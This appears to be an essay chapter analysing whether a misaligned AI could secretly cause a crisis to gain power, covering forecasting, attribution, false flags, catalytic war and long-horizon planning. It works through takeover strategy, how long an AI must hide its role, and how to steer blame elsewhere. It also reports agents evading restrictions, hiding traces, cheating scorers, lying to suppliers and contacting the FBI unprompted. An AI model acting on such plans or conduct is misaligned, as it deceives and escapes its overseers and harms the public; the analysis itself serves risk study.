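An AI could predict some features of a response by reading. Chatham House finds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom produce new ones. For example, American officials had a full draft of an amendment on HFCs, a group of industrial gases, years before governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase them down. The responses to the AI incidents mostly fit this pattern. The EU investigated under an act it had already passed, and California sued under laws that apply to any business. Australia, however, is creating a new regulator.

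So an AI could make a good list of what a government might do. It would then have to predict which options the government would choose, and when.

AI systems are already good at forecasting public events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which models and people give probabilities for questions that nobody can answer yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

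In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap is probably now small or closed.

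Tournament results support the same conclusion. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, where entrants forecast 60 events, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

An AI that matched the best human forecasters would still face a lot of uncertainty. A Brier score of 0.081 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points per question. That is impressive over hundreds of questions, because a forecaster can be wrong about many and still have a good record. An AI planning a secret crisis has only one attempt, and a badly wrong forecast could lead people to shut it down.

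### Predicting people in experiments and simulated wars

A planner needs to predict how people will react to its actions, which is similar to predicting the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict such results. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants. In each experiment, researchers had shown different messages or scenarios to different groups and compared their answers. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how Americans would respond to each version, then calculated the effects from its predictions.

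GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. An AI could probably use this ability to predict which of several warnings would frighten the public most. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects, and a survey experiment is easier to predict than a cabinet's decision. The experiment averages thousands of answers given within minutes by people who have no reason to outwit the researcher. A cabinet has perhaps twenty members who argue for weeks, take advice from intelligence agencies and make one decision.

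Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied something closer to a real crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

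The models reasoned in some detail about deception, reputation and each other's intentions. They also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way. In 86% of the games, an accident made an action go further than the model had intended. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline approached.

The models played against each other, so the games don't measure how well an AI predicts human leaders. But an AI that expected presidents to behave as these models did would predict far too much escalation. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises. U3 makes this kind of mistake when it hopes for a full nuclear war.

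### Forecasting the effect of one's own act

Forecasting tournaments ask how likely an event is. An AI deciding whether to cause a crisis needs to know how much its own action would change that likelihood. In the notation of causal inference, the effect of an action X on an outcome Y is:

P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X))

Here "do" means that somebody deliberately brings X about, instead of merely observing that it has happened.

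The research on emergencies shows why the difference matters. If declining democracies declare more emergencies, but the emergencies themselves do no harm, a forecaster could still use the 75% figure to treat a declaration as a warning sign, and would be right more often. Somebody who provoked an emergency to weaken a democracy would achieve nothing, despite that figure.

An AI would also have very few comparable cases to learn from. Bjørnskov and colleagues studied 853 declarations of emergency, but none followed a crisis that an AI had secretly caused, and hardly any happened when a government could have turned to a highly capable AI for help. The AI would have to extrapolate from pandemics, coups and data breaches, which differ from the crisis it planned in ways that might matter a great deal.

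People also change their behaviour in response to events and to each other. A private forecast of next month's inflation has no effect on inflation, but during a crisis, governments, rival companies and other AI systems would all be trying to work out what was happening. They also learn between crises. Since the summer of 2026, American agencies have told developers to expect agents to break through their controls, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. An AI that planned around how people reacted in July would already be using outdated information.

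Small causes can also change the course of events. After OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered the Australian health portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised for its handling of the matter. The delay probably strengthened the case for the compulsory reporting that Australia now plans, so an AI would have needed to predict that late email to predict Australia's response to the breach.

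A planner has some advantages over an ordinary forecaster. It knows when the crisis will start and what will cause it, while everyone else has to find out. It could also choose a kind of crisis whose effects it understands well, or rehearse by causing smaller incidents and watching the response. But rehearsals can expose the planner, and the reaction to a brief power cut is weak evidence of how a government would behave after a month without electricity.

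### Four branch points

Uncertainty accumulates over a series of decisions, as it does over the steps of a story. Take the AI that brings down a country's payment networks in order to run the replacement. It has to predict four decisions correctly:

1. The government keeps its AI systems connected while it investigates.
2. It asks an AI to rebuild the networks, instead of relying on human engineers and cash.
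3. It chooses this AI over a competitor's.
4. It leaves the AI in charge after payments are working again.

If the AI has a 70% chance of being right about each decision, given that it was right about the earlier ones, its chance of being right about all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. It would need an 84% chance on each decision to have an even chance of getting all four right, and almost 95% on each to have an 80% chance.

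The 24% figure assumes that the AI has a 70% chance of predicting each decision correctly, regardless of whether it predicted the others correctly. If all four decisions depended mainly on one thing, such as how far the prime minister trusted AI, an AI that judged this correctly might predict all of them. Its chance of getting all four right could then be as high as 70%.

A better reply to the calculation is that the AI only needs events to stay within a range that suits it, even if some of its predictions are wrong. The government might reject the AI's plan for the whole network but let it run card payments, which could be enough. U3 benefited from its war even though the war didn't go nuclear. If half of the AI's wrong predictions were harmless, its chance of an acceptable result at each stage would rise from 70% to 85%, and its chance over all four stages to about 52%.

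An AI could also adjust as events unfolded. If the AI in the payments example could repair half of the remaining failures, its chance of success would be 92.5% at each stage and about 73% overall. These two kinds of flexibility together triple the original figure without making any prediction more accurate.

But the AI can only adjust while it is still able to act, and each adjustment gives investigators something else to notice. If the government is slow to choose a contractor, the AI can improve its offer or cause another outage, but it may be unable to do either if the government disconnects its AI systems on the first day. The AI therefore most needs to predict the government's first decision correctly, and that decision depends largely on whether officials suspect an AI.

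## Could an AI cause a crisis without being identified?

Officials can suspect an AI without being able to prove anything. The evidence needed to attribute a crisis to an AI depends on who has to act on that conclusion. A court needs much stronger evidence to convict somebody than a minister needs to stop trusting a contractor.

### Technical, intelligence and political judgements

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of degree rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't, and that it involves three kinds of judgement. Technical analysts use traces on the affected machines to work out how the attack happened. Intelligence analysts combine those traces with other information to work out what the whole operation looked like and what sort of attacker was behind it. Political leaders decide who was responsible,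 why they did it and how to respond.

Conclusions usually become less certain as an investigation moves from technical evidence to political judgment. Traces on a machine may show exactly how an intruder got in, but analysts can't read a motive from them, so they have to propose explanations and test them. The political conclusion is even further from the physical evidence and rests partly on assumptions. This is why Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it".

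An AI that left no technical traces could still come under suspicion. Rid and Buchanan point out that suspicion sometimes begins with other intelligence, or with the political situation, before anyone has found a technical sign of an attack. If a plague left one AI running much of the economy, people would ask who had gained from it. Having gained would prove little, since vaccine makers also profit from pandemics they didn't cause, but it would give investigators a reason to examine the AI.

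There are also many more cyber incidents than investigators, so the effort put into finding a culprit often depends on how much damage was done. A company may not investigate a harmless intrusion at all, but an emergency serious enough to make a government hand power to an AI would attract an enormous investigation. The AI could avoid that only by doing enough damage to stop investigators from working, which would probably cripple the government too.

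Biological attacks can be hard to trace. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man and didn't publicly name its final suspect until 2008. Years after COVID-19 began, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. Outbreaks can also occur naturally, whereas someone must be behind an intrusion into a computer network. Of the crises in the takeover stories, a plague like Sable's is probably the easiest to pass off as natural, although people would question whether a cold followed by twelve cancers was natural.

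### How long must the cause stay hidden?

The strategy works only if the cause stays hidden until people can no longer take back the authority the AI has gained. For Sable that takes years, because Sable depends on human power stations and GPUs until it becomes superintelligent. U3 releases its pathogens two weeks after its war begins, and after that it hardly matters whether people know U3 caused the war.

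Suppose that investigators have a 5% chance of identifying the AI in any month, given that they haven't already done so. The AI then has a 95% chance of staying hidden for one month, but only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years (0.95 multiplied by itself 24 times). To have an 80% chance of staying hidden for two years, it would have to keep the monthly risk below 1%. The real risk would vary over time: it might fall as evidence disappeared, or jump if a human helper talked.

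Identification may also be a higher bar than investigators need to reach. Let B be the benefit to a government of giving an AI emergency powers if the AI is innocent, and L the loss if the AI caused the emergency. If officials think there is a probability p that the AI is responsible, they should refuse when:

pL > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + L)

If the loss would be nine times as large as the benefit, a 10% suspicion is enough to justify refusing, even though no prosecutor would bring a case on that basis.

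Governments do not use this formula to make decisions, but it shows why a desperate emergency helps the AI. If refusing its help would be as disastrous as trusting a guilty system, B equals L, and officials should accept the help unless they think the AI probably caused the emergency. The formula also assumes that their only choice is this AI or no help. If they can use a competitor's system or human engineers instead, B is small, and even a slight suspicion should make them switch.

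### Mukden, Mainila and the Lavon affair

Human governments and armies have staged attacks and blamed others for them. These operations, known as false flags, show what exposure can cost.

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the army used the incident as an excuse to occupy Manchuria. In October 1932, a League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, though it did not say outright that Japanese officers had planted the bomb. The full story came out after the Second World War, through the Tokyo war crimes trials and later a participant's account. Japan left the League in 1933 and kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

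On 26 November 1939, the Soviet Union announced that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at the border village of Mainila. Finland denied this and proposed a joint investigation, but Soviet forces invaded four days later. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December over the invasion. Moscow kept to its story for decades, until historians gained access to Soviet military records in the 1990s and found no sign of the deaths. By then the truth made no practical difference, because Finland had given up about a tenth of its territory in March 1940 and Russia still holds nearly all of it.

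The Lavon affair ended differently. In July 1954, Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs in Egypt, including at American libraries. The planners expected people to blame the Muslim Brotherhood or other local groups, and hoped the apparent instability would persuade Britain to keep its troops in the Suez Canal zone. One bomb caught fire early in an agent's pocket, and the Egyptian police arrested the group within weeks of the first attack. Britain signed the withdrawal agreement that October. Egypt hanged two of the agents, and Israel's defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned.

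Exposure did little harm to Japan and the Soviet Union because they relied on their armies to take territory. They needed an excuse to invade, and once they held the land, nobody could take it back by proving that the excuse was false. The Israeli planners needed the British government to change its mind voluntarily, so they had no other way to get what they wanted once the police caught their agents.

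An AI hoping that a frightened government will give it authority is in the same position as the Israeli planners, because it depends on consent that people can withdraw. An AI that already has weapons and factories, as U3 does, is more like the Kwantung Army and can survive exposure, but it is also much closer to being able to seize power directly.

An AI differs from human plotters in ways that could make it harder or easier to identify. An AI working only through copies of itself would have no frightened agent who might confess under questioning. But its developer may keep a written record of its reasoning, while Japan's military had no such record of its officers' private thoughts. Sable and U3 also use human helpers, who could talk.

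These three cases also came to light. If a government staged an attack and was never found out, historians would have recorded the attack as genuine. Mukden and Mainila at least show that a false flag can succeed even when many people abroad doubt the story from the start.

### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other. Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) discussed it as one way a nuclear war might start. In a simple version, a third country secretly attacks one superpower, which blames its rival and retaliates before anyone can identify the real attacker.

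U3 tries something similar when it sets the United States and China against each other. The main attraction for an AI is that the deception only has to last until the fighting starts, since two countries that have already sunk each other's ships may not stop when they learn who provoked them. In Clymer's story, the president goes to war partly because he doesn't want to admit a mistake.

Whether this would work depends on how much time leaders think they have. A government has a reason to fire quickly on poor evidence if it expects to lose its missiles in a first strike, but it can wait and investigate if they are on submarines that would survive an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such forces, and in 1963 they set up a direct communications link so that their leaders could consult each other in a crisis. People can also doubt a warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav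 Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

The political scientist James Johnson applied the idea to AI in a 2021 article on "catalytic nuclear war". He argued that AI makes it easier for third parties, including groups much smaller than a state, to provoke a nuclear crisis, for example with convincing disinformation. He was mainly concerned with people using AI as a tool. A misaligned AI could use the same means, but it would need its data centres to survive the war, and the two countries might unite against it if they discovered the deception in time. No third party has ever started a nuclear war, so the argument depends on reasoning about how leaders would behave.

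### How people traced the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how long it takes to identify an AI. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI agent was responsible but didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

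OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found signs of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

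The table compares this with three other cases. All the dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Developer identified | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | June | OpenAI, around August | Around August, by OpenAI itself | By 24 September |
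| Breaches of three organisations during tests (Anthropic models) | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | By 30 July, by Anthropic itself | 30 July |
| Unauthorised activity on public websites (OpenAI agents) | March to September | Outside researchers, by early September | Early September | Early September |

The Australian case took much longer to identify than the one at Hugging Face. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, dates the intrusion to June. OpenAI emailed a public address of the Australian government on 10 September, and the message took another five days to reach its cybersecurity department. On 24 September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia had disclosed the agent's access to non-public government information. The government therefore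 learned about the intrusion about three months after it happened, and only because the developer told it.

The breaches by Anthropic's Claude models went back to April and happened during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express (2026) reports that Google and Meta have since disclosed similar incidents.

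People were fastest to trace the attack that did the most damage to its victim, which fits Rid and Buchanan's point about damage and effort. But four cases can't establish a pattern, and Hugging Face was unusually well placed to investigate. It is a technology company, and an AI-assisted system gave it the first sign of the attack (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

An AI that causes an emergency in the hope of being trusted to handle it could be disconnected before anyone identifies it as the cause. In the Hugging Face incident, the company announced that an AI agent was responsible four days before anyone knew which developer had built it. A government in the same position would have a reason to disconnect its AI systems before it knew which one to blame.

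### Warnings without understanding

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack nine days after it started, but its agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. They took the system offline, and testing resumed two days later.

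Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The people in charge of incident response had evidence but, OpenAI says, did not realise at the time that the agents had a message board, or what it meant.

The discovery involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from activity on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so it would probably have identified the company anyway, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

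Identifying the models did not settle who was to blame, either. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the AI as acting on its own, because people had chosen to switch off its safeguards. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* contrasts his view with that of Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who agreed on which models had carried out the attack but called it the most autonomous use of a language model in hacking so far.

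### What were the agents trying to do?

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

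Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. They wanted to cheat, and believed that an automated scorer would disqualify them if it detected how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. They were not trying to frighten anybody or gain authority, so the incident was not a manufactured crisis.

Some of the agents concealed or altered traces of their activity, but Greenblatt writes in his own summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. As a typical example of the most severe cases, he describes an agent that proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description. The agents' exposure is therefore limited evidence about an AI that expects to be investigated, which would be much harder to catch than agents that use a system their developer can search to exchange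 tens of thousands of messages about cheating.

A large operation is harder to keep secret, though, whatever the motive. The message board let the agents do things that none of them could have done alone, but it also left an enormous record. An AI preparing a war or a plague would also have to coordinate a lot of work, and it might need to choose between working with many copies of itself and leaving little evidence.

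### Who holds the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues could establish the agents' motive because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Outsiders without such access have learned less, but still a surprising amount.

In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been using a German-language wiki as a message board. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and asked it to look for similar activity elsewhere. Within hours, he was finding websites that the report hadn't mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, identified 18 previously undisclosed sites that agents had used between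 May and July. In The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, he said there was almost certainly more that nobody knew about.

The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours reconstructing what OpenAI's agents had done between March and September, using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents had probably started with ordinary research tasks, such as collecting health statistics. When they had trouble getting the data, they went around their restrictions and probed other organisations' websites for weaknesses. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company counted 55 targeted websites, including those of the FBI's crime database and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was already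 public.

A small team without special access completed this reconstruction in two days, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch a misaligned AI. But it came more than six months after the earliest activity, and only after others had raised the alarm. The agents also changed their approach so often that their activity was hard to recognise as the work of one group. Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data or tell whether they had hidden evidence on purpose. The team would need the developer's transcripts and the affected organisations' records to answer those questions.

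Developers do not always want to investigate further. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a Reuters report that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Willison thought a cover-up would make no sense because so much of the evidence was already on public websites.

A misaligned AI could also control the evidence used to investigate it. U3 controls what safety experiments at its developer, OpenEye, appear to show, so OpenEye's records would be useless as evidence against it. Outside investigators could face a similar problem if they depended on the suspected AI to analyse the data. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack on it with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines,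 so the investigation didn't depend on a model from the company responsible. Competing AI systems make this independence possible, as long as they aren't working together.

### The cases nobody has found

Incidents that nobody has detected can't appear in a table of detection dates. Suppose AI systems caused ten serious incidents, and people traced five within a week and never traced the others. The known cases would suggest that attribution takes a week, when it failed half the time. The outside researchers' discoveries show that OpenAI's first disclosures were incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers found activity both before and after the period that the first report on the wiki covered.

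The missing cases are more likely to be small than large. A visit to a statistics website can go unnoticed for months because it hurts nobody. People would notice a plague or the collapse of a payment network, although they could mistake its cause. The main uncertainty about a manufactured crisis is therefore how often people would accept a false explanation. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about that because the agents didn't offer one. They never tried, for example, to make Hugging Face blame China or a criminal gang.

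### Officials facing an attack of unknown origin

RAND has tested what officials might do in a crisis before they know its cause. It has run 52 sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercises, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the programme. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. One scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it.

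The players acted as senior officials advising the American president. In the first half of the two-hour exercise, they learned that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world. They had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

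The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which would call for rapid military preparations around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need to work closely with China to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States would find it very hard to prepare for war with China while cooperating closely with it.

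An AI could gain a lot if someone else were blamed for the crisis. If it persuaded American officials that China was responsible, they would turn against the country whose help they most needed, which is roughly what U3 achieves. The players also said they would favour more aggressive action if they couldn't tell whether another attack was coming. Uncertainty about the culprit could therefore make a government more dangerous to its rivals, even if no one planted false evidence.

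The exercise does not show that officials would make this mistake. The organisers told the players the true cause at the halfway point, so nobody had to discover it. The players also knew the exercise was about AI, which probably made them quicker to suspect an AI than they would be in a real emergency. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and similar organisations.

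RAND's European exercises involved more officials but dealt with a different problem, criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. Both problems could make it harder for officials to notice that an AI was acting on its own behalf.

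In the American exercise, however, the players identified several measures they thought worth taking no matter who was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. An AI could therefore avoid all blame for an attack and still lose access to the computers it needed. The players were less sure that the government could take these measures, because they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the United States could shut down only the dangerous ones.

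## Could an AI carry out a plan that takes months?

An AI that manufactures a crisis has to hide its role for as long as the plan lasts, and it has to keep doing everything else correctly too. For the AI that brings down a country's payment networks in order to run the replacement, the plan has four stages:

1. Preparation: the AI gets access to the networks and builds a reputation as a system that could repair them.
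2. Trigger: it causes a failure large enough to frighten the government, but not so large that it loses its own electricity and chips.
3. Steering the response: it gets the government to choose it over human engineers and competing systems.
4. Keeping what it gained: it stays in charge after payments are working again.

Each stage depends on the one before. If nobody considers the AI for the job, the failure only helps a competitor. If engineers can fix the failure in an afternoon, the AI has no response to steer and gains no authority to keep.

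Carlsmith describes two properties that an AI needs for any plan of this kind. The first is enough "execution coherence" to carry out the plan it chose earlier, instead of dropping it for other priorities. The second is an adequate time horizon, which means that the AI cares about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith thinks developers are already building the first property into their systems, because customers want AI that can finish a week-long project. He is less sure about the second, since many useful tasks end quickly, although some, such as managing somebody's retirement savings, do not. METR uses "time horizon" differently, to describe what an AI is able to do.

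### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

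The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work by itself. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The first three rows below come from figures METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
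|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals get wider because METR can only place the curve accurately if a model fails some of the tasks, and the newest models fail very few. In January, 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that higher values were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model an 80% horizon of about four hours, although other reports put it nearer three.

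In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, a shortcut that would not be available to an AI trying to steer a government.

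On 20 November, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

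### From a week to six months

These figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, the curve through those two points has a simple form:

p/(1 − p) = h/t

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve of the same shape, its odds on a task that takes a person a month (160 hours) would be 40 to 160, or a 20% chance of success. On a 1,000-hour task, about six months of work, its chance would be 4%. Using three hours for the 80% horizon raises both figures only slightly.

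If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 1,000 hours after about 17 months. This is a large extrapolation from only a few long tasks, whose times are estimates. But it suggests that a low chance of success today would protect people only temporarily.

A plan that lasts six months may contain much less than six months of difficult work, since an AI might spend most of the time waiting. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could each solve one. A plan's length in METR's sense depends on how much of the work builds on earlier work.

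### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's tasks are easier than a political plan in several ways. METR's original paper lists most of these differences, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few can be ruined by a single mistake. A manufactured crisis involves opponents, and one mistake can end it. Witkin concludes that the measurements are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity. That goes too far, because an AI that couldn't finish a day of programming would be unlikely to manage a secret campaign. But success at programming is much weaker evidence that an AI could manage one.

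Records of real work give lower figures. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

Naam calculates from company data that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

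Part of this gap exists because METR times people who don't know the project, while the other figure is for employees who do. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If so, 16 minutes of an employee's work could take a newcomer well over two hours, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about three. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the models improve. The real tasks are still harder for AI, but the gap doesn't show that METR's figures are wrong by a factor of 33.

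Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six of the best AI models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### A network attack and a vending machine

Two other tests come closer to sustained work towards one goal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and 22 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean that the model completed each step about 96% of the time it tried.

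The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore measured whether an AI could link many steps together, but not whether it could do so undetected.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, an AI runs a simulated vending machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. When the test came out in 2025, every model broke down in some runs. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

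Newer models do much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in a later version of the test, which starts with $500 and covers a simulated year. It also lied to suppliers, fixed prices with competitors and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. An AI can therefore keep up a profitable and dishonest strategy for a simulated year. But this is easier than seizing power, because simulated customers don't call the police and a bad week loses the business only some of its money.

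### Forty steps, with and without repairs

Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan just as they do over a series of predictions. If a plan has 40 steps and one failure ruins it:

- 95% reliability on each step gives 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.
- 99% reliability on each step gives 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

Correcting errors helps here too. Suppose the AI makes an error on 5% of the steps but corrects four out of five in time to prevent damage. Only 1% of its steps then fail, so its chance of completing the plan rises from 13% without corrections to 67%.

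This kind of improvement explains much of the growth in time horizons. In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. A later 2025 version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

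An AI can get far when it can find every error, as it can in mathematics. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Sable keeps quiet about solving. The first proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If one line in a million had been wrong, there would have been about 17 errors, but the computer would have rejected each one and the authors could have tried again.

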